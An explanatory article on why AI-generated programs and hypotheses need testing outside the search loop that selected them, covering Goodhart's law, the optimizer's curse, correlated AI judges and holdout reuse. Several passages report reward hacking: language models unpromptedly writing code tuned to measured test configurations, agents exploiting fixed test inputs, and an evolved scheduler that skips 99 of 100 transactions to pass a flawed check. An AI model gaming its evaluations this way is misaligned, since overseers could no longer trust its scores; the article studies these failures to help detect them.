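# Testing AI-Generated Hypotheses and Tools Outside the Environment That Produced Them

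## What counts as an outside test of something an AI made?

AI systems now produce large numbers of programs, scientific hypotheses, training methods and designs for other AI systems, and an automatic test usually decides which to keep. An outside test, or *external test*, checks one of these products on tasks, data or outcomes from a source that had no part in producing it. Such checks are slow. Ryan Cory-Wright of Imperial College London argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily speed up to match the rate at which AI produces hypotheses, so verification has become the bottleneck.

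### The loop of proposing and selecting

Most of these systems run some version of one loop. The system proposes something, a test scores it, the system keeps it or throws it away, and the next proposal starts from whatever survived. Each thing proposed is a *candidate*, and the score that decides its fate is the *selection signal*. The data, tasks, simulator, models and scoring rule that the loop works with make up its *generating environment*. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round for a self-improving system as

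A(t+1) = R( A(t), F(P(A(t))) ).

A(t) is the current version of the system, P generates a candidate from it, F attaches feedback to the candidate, and R selects what to keep for the next round. The candidate may be code, revised instructions, a store of memories or new model weights. In *ASI-Evolve* (2026), the Researcher component uses a language model to write a complete program, and the Engineer component runs it and returns several measurements, one of which is the score.

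Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, generated and tested its own rules of thumb. But its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). Current systems use an automatic score to do most of that filtering.

Suppose an AI model has to speed up a program that sorts lists of numbers. In each round, the model rewrites the program, and a script runs the new version on three lists, of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 numbers. The script rejects the new version if it sorts any list incorrectly. Otherwise, the version's score is how many times faster than the original it ran, averaged over the three lists. The highest-scoring version so far becomes the starting point for the next round. After two hundred rounds, the best version has a score of 2.0.

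The model may have found a better way to sort. Or the program may now first check the length of the list, run specially tuned code if the length is exactly 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, and run the original code otherwise. Both programs would score 2.0, but on a list of 5,000 numbers, the second would be no faster than the program the search started from.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), Gallego had language models optimise computational routines over 10 to 15 rounds, with three measured configurations per task. Each round returned a speed and a correctness verdict for each configuration, and a new version replaced the current one only if it beat it. Without being prompted to, the models wrote code that favoured the measured configurations, and 30% of the winning versions lost their advantage in held-out tests.

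Speed on three lists is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. When a candidate raises the score without achieving what the score should measure, researchers call it *reward hacking*. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep such a candidate along with the good ones.

Economists and social scientists ran into this problem with human institutions. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates, which the Bank used as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit. For the Bank's preferred measure of money, the relation broke down within a couple of years. Similar relations were failing in most developed countries, and the central bank's chosen indicator almost always failed worst. Goodhart's 1997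 memoir, *Whither Now?*, recalls how he turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia: once a government relies on a statistical regularity "for control purposes, that regularity will collapse". This is Goodhart's law, which later writers have split into four variants. The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the 1970s: the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more the number distorts the activity it should monitor. One of his cases was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors by their pupils' gains on a test; the contractors taught the answers to particular test questions. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes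 a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a sentence from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), which said that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

### Training, validation and test data

A standard partial remedy in machine learning is to split the data into three sets. The search writes and revises its candidates using *training* data. The finished candidates are then compared on a *validation set*, and only the winner is scored on *test* data. The test data are needed because the winner probably owes some of its lead on the validation set to luck, so its validation score tends to be too high.

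*Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) describes a search that keeps training, validation and testing separate. The candidates were programs for constructing a type of quantum error-correcting code. Training used two fixed random seeds (numbers that determine the chance events in a run) at two problem sizes. The search compared two ways of generating programs, with four runs of each, but the language model stopped responding partway through. The researchers then cut every run to seven candidates, 56 in all, using a rule based only on which responses had arrived. They did this before they had any validation or test results, so the cut could not favour programs that later did well. They then used four new seeds to choose one program from the best three in each run, which left eight programs to test.

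Data labeled "holdout" may not provide an outside test. In *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026), the search evolves programs that help an AI model read scientific charts. It ranks a pool of up to ten programs by training accuracy, and after 25 generations it returns the program that did best on a "holdout" portion of the data. Because the search uses the holdout to choose the final program, the holdout is a validation set. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes that a system accept a change only if it improves results on a fixed hold-out suite, so the suite's results affect every decision the loop makes. Repeated scoring on the same data, when earlier scores influence later candidates, is called *adaptive reuse*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) classes it as a failure of generalization, on the grounds that a score extends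 to new cases only if the evaluation data and the tested model are independent of each other.

In the strict sense, a *held-out set* is used only after search and selection are finished. *EvoViM* (2026), which evolves programs for agents that explore an environment by sight, meets that standard. After the last generation, the researchers freeze the surviving program and only then run it on seeds not used in development. The agent starts each of these episodes with an empty memory.

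### Held-out data can share the flaws of their source

Test data can be held out without being external. "Held-out" describes when the search had access to the data, and "external" describes where the data came from, though the two are often confused. Suppose the winning sorting program mishandles minus signs, and the script that makes the lists draws only whole numbers between 0 and 999,999. The researchers could set aside ten thousand lists from that script until the search ended, and the program would sort all of them correctly. It would still fail on a column of winter temperatures that included values below zero.

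Social scientists distinguish an experiment's internal validity from its external validity. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) defines *internal validity* as whether the treatment made a difference in that particular experiment, and *external validity* as the extent to which the effect holds for other populations, settings, treatments and measurements. In its example, nine school systems turn a researcher away before a tenth agrees to take part. The researcher can make a sound comparison within the tenth by randomly assigning pupils to the new teaching method or the old one. But a system that volunteers probably has higher morale and less fear of inspection than the other nine, and the method may work only in schools like that. Randomly setting aside some of its pupils for a final check would not show whether the method works elsewhere,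 since they attend the same schools.

For the sorting program, internal validity is whether the new version really was faster on those three lists, or only seemed faster because another job was slowing the machine when the original ran. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), a group of AI agents sped up programs for an AI chip, and timings on the shared device were noisy enough that the loop needed a repeated statistical test before it accepted a change. AI evaluators use the terms internal and external validity a little differently. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), internal validity is about how reliably a benchmark measures, which can suffer if, for instance, it has too few examples or wrong labels. External validity is how well benchmark performance translates to real-world settings.

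Software researchers also use "external" in a sense that has little to do with origin. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026) describes a search over programs that compute the quantities physicists use to predict particle collisions. The search scores these programs with an "external" evaluator, meaning one outside the files the coding agent can edit, which is a good defence against tampering. But the scores also decide which programs become parents of the next generation, so the evaluator is part of the generating environment. Its test is therefore an *internal test*, however well it is protected from tampering.

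Data can come from outside a project and still not provide an outside test. If a company lent its own data files to the sorting project and the script used them for scoring in every round, the search would favor candidates that did well on those files, so the files would be part of the environment.

### Five distances

Campbell and Stanley's discussion of external validity points out that an experiment demonstrates an effect only for the conditions that the experimental and control groups shared, down to the barometric pressure and their orientation in the magnetic field. Strictly, nobody can generalize from it. People do so anyway by guessing which conditions they can disregard, and then checking some of the guesses. A researcher studying teaching can safely ignore the magnetic field, which would matter in a study of iron bars. Scientists assume that events close together in time, space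 and measured value tend to follow the same laws, so the guesses get riskier as conditions move further from those of the original experiment.

A tester can move away from the generating environment in five ways, each of which replaces a guess with an observation.

1. *Fresh draws from the same source.* The script makes new lists of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 numbers. A program that had stored the sorted answers to the old lists would fail. This removes the assumption that the lists used in the search were typical of their *task distribution*, the population of tasks, with their frequencies, from which the script draws. Nothing else has changed, so the test remains internal. The held-out seeds in *EvoViM* sit at about this distance.

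2. *New settings of the same task.* Now the lists have 5,000 numbers, or three million, or include negative values. The tester no longer has to assume that three lengths and one range of values can stand for all the others. The program with special code for three lengths falls from 2.0 to 1.0 at this point.

3. *New task families or datasets.* The tester brings surnames, hospital admission times that are already nearly in order, and sales records in which most entries repeat. Lists like these drop the assumption that the program's advantage did not depend on some peculiarity of evenly scattered random numbers. They are most informative if someone collected them for an unrelated purpose.

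4. *Other models, machines or scales.* The program runs on a different processor, or on a billion numbers spread over many computers. A version tuned to the memory layout of one chip may lose its lead. For a prompt or an agent design, the equivalent move is to swap in another language model. What goes is the assumption that the surroundings made no difference. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that machine learning traditionally relied on repeated controlled experiments at the target scale; when researchers use a smaller proxy model instead, whether the result carries over becomes a question of external validity.

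5. *Outcomes in the world.* A company installs the program in its database and measures how long customers wait. This removes the assumption that sorting speed was worth improving. If sorting took up 2% of the wait, a program twice as fast saves the customer 1%.

*Transfer* means that a candidate keeps its advantage under conditions that the search did not use. A claim of transfer means little without the distance between those conditions and the ones the search used. Success at one of the five distances does not guarantee success at the nearer ones. For example, the program with three special cases could keep its 2.0 on a new processor if tested on the same three lengths, yet lose it on other lengths.

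In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, agents sped up chip programs by an average of about 9.3 times in a live competition. That figure comes from one run, one chip and three programs, and the final versions ran only on inputs the organisers generated, never with the weights of a real model. The agents had also proposed shortcuts that exploited fixed test inputs, so the study recommends a grader that varies the inputs. The speed-up may well be real on that chip, but the evidence barely tests the third distance and doesn't test the fourth or fifth.

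Covering many conditions in the first experiment helps. Campbell and Stanley praised a 1958 study by Page, which found that brief written comments on examination papers improved pupils' later results. The effect held across 74 teachers, 12 school systems, six grades and 2,139 students, with almost no sign that it varied among them. A sorting program that had outperformed others on inputs of dozens of lengths and several kinds of data would have similarly broad support.

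Testing farther from the original environment can make results harder to interpret, however, because the two kinds of validity often conflict. If the company installs the new sorting program and buys faster disks in the same month, nobody can tell which change shortened the wait. Campbell and Stanley also noted that physics and chemistry advanced with little concern for representative conditions and a great deal for whether independent researchers could repeat the result. A researcher can therefore learn more about why a program is fast from an artificial test that isolates one cause than from a realistic test in which several causes mix, although the company learns less from the artificial test about whether to install the program.

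## Why is passing the test that selected it weak evidence?

The sorting program that scored 2.0 was the best of two hundred versions, and the same test both scored and selected it. Part of the score may be luck, and part may come from a mistake the program and the test share. Or the test may accurately measure the wrong thing. A second test helps a great deal with luck but often does very little about the other two problems.

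### The winner's luck

Suppose each candidate has a true quality q, and the test returns a score x = q + e, where e is noise from, say, a busy machine or an easy batch of questions. Across candidates, q is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The noise is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and is independent of quality, so the test isn't biased toward any candidate. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have standard deviation √(s² + σ²).

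The search keeps the best of n candidates. If someone draws n numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the largest averages some constant κ(n), which is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's score therefore averages

κ(n) × √(s² + σ²).

To find how much of this is quality, multiply by s² / (s² + σ²), the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. (With normal distributions, this fraction converts any candidate's score into its expected quality.) The winner's true quality then averages

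κ(n) × s² / √(s² + σ²).

If 100 candidates have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores about 5.6 on average. Only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from quality, so the winner's true quality is about 1.1 and the other 4.5 is luck. If the noise falls to 0.5, the winner scores about 2.8, but its true quality is about 2.2. Comparing two such projects by their winning scores would therefore favor the one whose winner is about half as good.

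Testing more candidates is a poor substitute for reducing the test's noise. With noise of 2, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's average score from 5.6 to 8.6, but its true quality only from 1.1 to 1.7. Testing each of the original 100 four times and averaging the results halves the noise and raises the winner's true quality to about 1.8, with 400 tests instead of 10,000.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. When a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the highest, it should expect that project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good projects and noise of standard deviation 1, the expected shortfall is 0.85. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best project 73% of the time, and the expected shortfall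 is 0.54. The paper originally reported 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer's estimate is over-optimistic, but its choice isn't bad. In the example with 100 candidates, the top scorer is still the right one to take, since it is worth 1.1 on average and a candidate picked at random is worth 0. The mistake is to believe its score of 5.6. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. The problem also arises when companies compare versions of a product in randomized trials, because the measured effects of the versions they choose to launch are inflated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026)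 proposes a correction.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen language model was given its current instructions and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of selection items. The paper measured held-out accuracy on another 600 items that the loop never used. With 16 selection items, the loop's final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, classifying bank customers' queries, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

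The larger selection set also led to better instructions on a question-classification task, where the smaller of two models had an actual gain of 24.2 points with 256 items and 13.7 with 16. Set size made no clear difference on school mathematics problems, but no version of the loop raised scores much there.

Most of the rewrites in these loops did harm. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of them improved on the current instructions, depending on the setting. A loop that accepts only apparent gains will still accept a harmful change when noise hides the harm, even with a single candidate. In Hu and Tang's example, one candidate has a true effect of −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The candidate passes only if the noise exceeds +1. In those cases the noise averages 1.53, so the logged gain averages about 0.5 even though the change causes a real loss of 1.

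In principle, a researcher can correct the winner's measured lead by multiplying it by the fraction s² / (s² + σ²). Hu and Tang estimated this fraction from a loop's own logs. With 16 items, the winners' measured lead over the other candidates in their round was 5.0 points too high on average, and the correction reduced that error to 0.6 points. The correction doesn't account for the extra inflation that builds up when the loop reuses the same items round after round, for which statisticians have separate bounds. It also doesn't help if the errors aren't random.

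### A second test that makes the same mistakes

Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates, and 10 of them are good. A test passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, so 8 good candidates and about 50 bad ones survive. About 14% of the survivors are good, although the test gave the right verdict on 95% of the candidates. Bad candidates are so common that even a small error rate fills the pool with them. (A test that passed only one bad candidate in 10,000 would leave a pool that was about 99% good.)

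The survivors could then take a second test with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first test's, a bad candidate that passed the first test still has only a 5% chance of passing the second. The second test then passes 6.4 of the 8 good candidates and about 2.5 of the 50 bad ones, so about 72% of what remains is good. If the second test instead repeats the first test's errors, every survivor passes again and the share of good candidates stays at 14%, although the researcher can now report two passes instead of one.

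Real pairs of tests fall somewhere in between, and for AI judges there are measurements. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much statistical information as

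n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which comes to 3.5 for this panel. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They all went wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and by the formula the three were worth about 1.4.

The table applies correlations of these sizes to the 1,000 candidates. It assumes the correlation is the same among good candidates as among bad ones, so the last column is only a rough guide.

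| Error correlation between the two tests | Where Hossain and colleagues found it | Good candidates among those that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nowhere; full independence | 72% |
| 0.07 | a frontier judge paired with an open one | 53% |
| 0.21 | the main panel of ten judges | 35% |
| 0.56 | three frontier judges from different companies | 20% |
| 1 | nowhere; the same test twice | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.07 between two judges removes a good part of the benefit of adding the second, because bad candidates far outnumber good ones. Choosing the second judge from another company doesn't seem to help. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers as between three Gemini models from Google. Greater variety also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. The three frontier judges, voting together, were right on 93.3% of one set of comparisons,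 while a more varied panel of eleven was right on 91.5%.

Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when warned about its suspected weakness of reading instructions too literally. The study included only two decision models, so this may not hold for decision models in general.

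These studies compare judges with each other, but in a search loop the overlap between the judge and the system that generates the candidates matters more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When models graded other models, each judge overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The inflation was often worst for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a search that relies on such a judge could discard its best candidates.

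A test can share the flaws of what it tests even when no judge is involved. A language model that overlooks negative numbers when it writes a sorting program will probably overlook them again when it writes its tests. A drone designed in a simulator that ignores gusts of wind will also fly well in a second simulator built on the same equations.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relation to the goal. They often occur together in practice, but fresh data from the same source can reveal only some of them.

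*Regressional* Goodhart happens because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error. The optimizer's curse is the case where the error is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, when the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players. Measuring everyone again would reveal measuring mistakes, but the same tall people would still be chosen. Fresh data therefore reveal only the part of the error that changes from one measurement to the next.

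In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. Someone who used ordinary weather to learn how much damage each reading implies would underestimate the damage from a hurricane. More readings from ordinary weather wouldn't reveal the problem, and more hurricane readings from the same gauge would reveal it only if someone also recorded the damage.

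*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on the system changes the relation being relied on. A planner may use a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then build so many that they slow the wind. Any amount of fresh data from before the construction would fit the model, so the planner needs data from after it.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with other goals responds to the proxy. According to a common story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Counting another month's dead cobras would only have made the scheme look successful. Testing on fresh data can expose some adversaries, such as a pupil who has memorized last year's exam answers, but not a pupil who has learned that the marker gives full credit for any long answer.

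The best-known measurement of such effects in AI is now four years old. A *reward model* is a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its output as a score when they train chatbots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know what happens when a chatbot is pushed too hard toward a high score. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked what the gold model gave them. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

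R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would ordinarily write, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond d = α/β, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

The optimizer's curse can't explain the fall, because under the formula for normal noise, a higher score always means a higher expected quality, even if the gain is small. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better in the proxy's training data, selection will keep favoring longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

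Later theory showed that the shape of the error matters as well. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also model the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, the damage is mild. If enormous errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than enormous quality, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a *lower* true value, because nearly all the highest scores come from enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the standard safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot, doesn't solve this problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extended the mathematics to errors that depend on the goal.

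Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. Four years later, the models in *Gaming Without an Attacker* were strong enough to exploit a proxy unprompted.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a freak error of this sort in a comparison of three methods of evolving programs with a language model. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. With 40 runs per method, the best program from a method called AdaEvolve scored 21,277, about four times any earlier result. It scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, which the validity check missed because it looked only for repeated transactions, not missing ones. The second method's best program also left out some transactions and came second with 4,973. The third method's best program was the only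 one that scheduled every transaction, and it came last with 4,386.

Each evaluation on this task used a newly generated random workload, but fresh data from the same source made no difference. The extra search mattered because only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick, so someone who had run it once would probably have missed the flaw in the check.

Sometimes the proxy is a quicker version of the real measurement. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) looked for image transformations, short programs that alter training pictures (by cropping or flipping them, for instance) so that a classifier learns more from them. A brute-force search tried 6,000 combinations of standard operations per dataset, and language models wrote either 10 or 270 programs. To save time, they scored every candidate after a single epoch, or pass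 through the training data. They then retrained the ten highest scorers from each method for 20 epochs.

With a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, brute force had the highest average score of the five methods at selection but the lowest average accuracy after the longer training. Its best program went from 61% accuracy after one epoch to 81% after 20, while the best of ten programs from an off-the-shelf code model went from 47% to 87%. Across the 43 retrained candidates, the correlation between the early score and the final accuracy was −0.02. The early score was a better predictor on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where the correlation was 0.76.

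Shrestha and colleagues attribute the error to the size of the search, since the highest of thousands of noisy scores tends to belong to a candidate that is overrated. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, probably contributed, but their data suggest that much of the error was stable. When they scored the same 6,000 programs after one epoch on two different classifiers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, so chance probably had a limited effect. A more likely explanation is that strong transformations slow learning at the start and help later. TrivialAugment, a standard policy of random alterations, scored 47% after one epoch, compared with 58% for no alterations, but after 20 epochs it scored 80%, compared with 77%. If this explanation is right, repeating the one-epoch runs would have picked many of the same programs.

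The researchers also say they did not run a control in which they trained a small random sample of the 6,000 brute-force programs for 20 epochs, chosen without looking at the early scores. If those programs had done well, the selection rule would be at fault; if not, the language models were writing better transformations. Without that control, the experiment shows that the one-epoch score was a poor guide on this dataset, but not how much of brute force's poor performance came from using that score to select programs.

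### Does it matter when the evidence arrived?

Philosophers of science have long argued about a version of this question. A theory *predicts* a result if someone stated the theory before seeing the result, and *accommodates* it if someone built the theory to fit a result they already had. Most scientists find prediction more impressive, but philosophers disagree about whether they should.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence would be likely if the hypothesis were true and unlikely if it were false, regardless of which came first. Suppose two laboratories have the same program and the same test results, but one wrote the program before the tests and the other after. It would be odd to say that the program is faster in the first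 laboratory, or that anyone there has better grounds for thinking it fast.

John Worrall argues in *New Evidence for Old* (2002) and earlier work that whether evidence is novel depends on whether the theorist used it to construct the theory, not on when it was discovered. He calls evidence that wasn't used this way *use-novel*. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's 1915 theory gave the right drift without any constant adjusted to fit it, so the old observation could support the theory as strongly as a new observation would. By this standard, the score that a search used to pick a program is not novel evidence for that program. Worrall gives fitted data a limited role. Someone who already accepts that light is a wave can work out its wavelength from the stripes in an interference pattern. The stripes are then good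 evidence for that wavelength, but they add no support for the wave theory itself, because a different spacing could have been fitted just as easily with a different wavelength.

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Deborah Mayo argues that use-novelty is only a rough sign that a hypothesis has passed a *severe test*. A hypothesis passes such a test if it fits the data and would very probably have fitted worse had it been false. A teacher who averages a class's exam marks builds the hypothesis about that average entirely from the data, but doesn't need marks from another class to confirm it, because the method had almost no chance of giving a wrong answer.

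Searches do badly by this standard. Suppose every candidate has a true quality of 0 and the noise again has a standard deviation of 2. A single candidate named in advance has a 0.6% chance of scoring 5 or more, while the best of 100 has about a 46% chance. A score of 5 is therefore strong evidence that a candidate named in advance has a true quality above 0, but very little evidence that the best of 100 does.

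Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober replied to the Keynesian objection in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They agree that timing doesn't matter in itself, but they argue that an outsider can use it to infer something about how the theorist worked. Anyone with 20 noisy data points can find a curve with enough bends to pass through all of them, but it will probably miss the twenty-first by a wide margin because it has *overfitted*, following the noise as well as the trend. A theorist who hasn't seen the points can't have fitted their noise, so a successful prediction suggests that the theory captures the trend. If the outsider can inspect the method and confirm that it guarded against overfitting, prediction loses its advantage, and a theorist who fitted the theory to known results may even do better for having used more data. In the case of the two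 laboratories, the program is equally fast in both, but someone who knows only the scores has reason to put more trust in the first.

Mossel (2026) complains in *The Refutability Gap* that reports of discoveries by language models seldom include the failed attempts, so readers can't judge how heavily the successes were selected. This matters less for a formal proof, which anyone can check no matter how many attempts came before it, than for a program that was the fastest of an unknown number on a test the reader can't see.

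Researchers can also be misled by patterns in their own results. In Hu and Tang's first runs on the bank-query task, the loops with 16 items seemed to make the model worse, but there were only three runs, so the pattern could easily have been chance. The researchers recorded it as a hypothesis, along with their other predictions and an analysis plan, before doing eight new runs. The model ended worse than it began in four of the eight. Their prediction that the loops' reported scores would be less inflated with a larger selection set held up much better.

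A prediction can succeed without revealing errors in the source of the data. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the gold score after trying several on data for up to 1,000 answers per question, so its good fit to those data was accommodation. They then tested it on up to 60,000 answers, and it still fit, which is good evidence against overfitting. But the gold model supplied the "true" scores in both cases, so the test couldn't show whether people would have liked the answers.

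## How many times can a held-out set be used?

Strictly speaking, a held-out set can be used only once. After a search receives a score from the set, its next candidate may depend on that score, and the set has become a validation set. In practice, hardly anyone discards test data after one use, and researchers have reused some famous test sets for years with little apparent harm. How quickly reuse makes a set unreliable depends mostly on the set's size and how much information each result reveals, but also on the kind of candidates the search can produce.

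### How scores give away the answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to cheat in machine learning competitions that takes no skill. On Kaggle, a website that hosts these competitions, entrants predict labels that the organizers keep hidden, and a public leaderboard shows each entry's score. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and an entrant submits lists of coin flips. Each list is right about half the time, but some score slightly above half and some slightly below. The entrant discards the lists that scored below half and then, for each label, takes the majority vote of the rest. The remaining lists agree with the hidden labels a little more often than chance, and the vote combines these small agreements. With 500 lists and 4,000 labels, the vote should be right on about 58% of the labels, but on only 50% of any labels that the leaderboard didn't use.

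The entrant learns almost nothing from each score, but can combine 500 of them into a 501st entry that fits this particular set of labels. Adaptive reuse always works this way, even when nobody intends it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who seems careful. The analyst had 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a yes-or-no label decided by a coin flip, and set half of the records aside as a holdout. A variable qualified only if it correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest qualifying variables into a classifier. It was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout. On new data it was right 50% of the time, as any classifier would be with random labels. The analyst had used the holdout twice, first to check the variables and then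 to check the classifier. Cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held back, wouldn't have fixed this.

### Counting the feedback

*Gaming Without an Attacker* contains a theorem that limits how far reuse can inflate a score. It has four ingredients:

- N is the number of test cases, which must be independent random draws from the population of interest.
- B is the width of the scoring range for one case, so B is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.
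- k is the total feedback that the search receives, in bits. One yes-or-no answer is one bit.
- β is the chance of failure that the researcher will accept.

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's average score on the N cases exceeds its true average over the population by more than

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

For a single candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an overshoot larger than r by exp(−2Nr²/B²). A search that reacts to feedback doesn't fix its candidate in advance, but k bits allow only 2^k sequences of answers, and the answers so far determine the next candidate. Counting the starting candidate and those proposed along the way, the search could never have proposed more than 2^(k+1) candidates in total. In principle, someone could have listed them all before drawing the data. Adding up the bounds for every candidate on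 the list and setting the total equal to β gives the formula. The argument holds whatever the search's method or goal.

Suppose a search runs for ten rounds, tests on three configurations, and learns only whether each new candidate beat the current best. With β at 5%, the formula gives an r of about 1.33 B. This is wider than the whole scale, so the score comes with no useful guarantee. The table shows how many cases would reduce r to 0.1 B, or ten points on a 100-point scale.

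| Feedback to the search | Bits (k) | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None; one candidate fixed in advance | – | about 150 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | about 530 |
| Two hundred yes-or-no answers | 200 | about 7,100 |
| Ten rounds, each returning three full numerical scores | 1,920 | about 67,000 |

At this level of precision, each extra bit requires about 35 more cases. The third row has as many rounds as the search for a faster sorting program, which used three lists. The last row counts 64 bits per score, the usual size of a number in a computer, and assumes that each round returns only three scores, however many cases there are. If every added case also returned its own score, the feedback would grow as fast as the data, and r would stay near 14.9 B no matter how many cases were added.

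These figures are pessimistic for most real searches, because the theorem counts all the information the feedback could carry and a typical search uses only a small part of it. A timing may take up 64 bits, for example, but most of its digits are noise that no search could exploit.

However, the bound can't be much tighter in general. *Gaming Without an Attacker* also proves that a search using only yes-or-no comparisons can produce a candidate whose measured score exceeds its true score by an amount that grows as √(k/N), the same rate as in the formula. The proof assumes that programs can sort the test cases into many equally likely groups and do better on some groups than on others. This is a strong assumption for weather forecasts but an ordinary one for code, since a program that can read the size of its input can do this with an if-statement. In the smallest example, with 48 cases and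 six yes-or-no answers, the theorem guarantees that the measured score exceeds the true score by at least about 3 points out of 100 on average, and in simulations the average gap was about 14 points.

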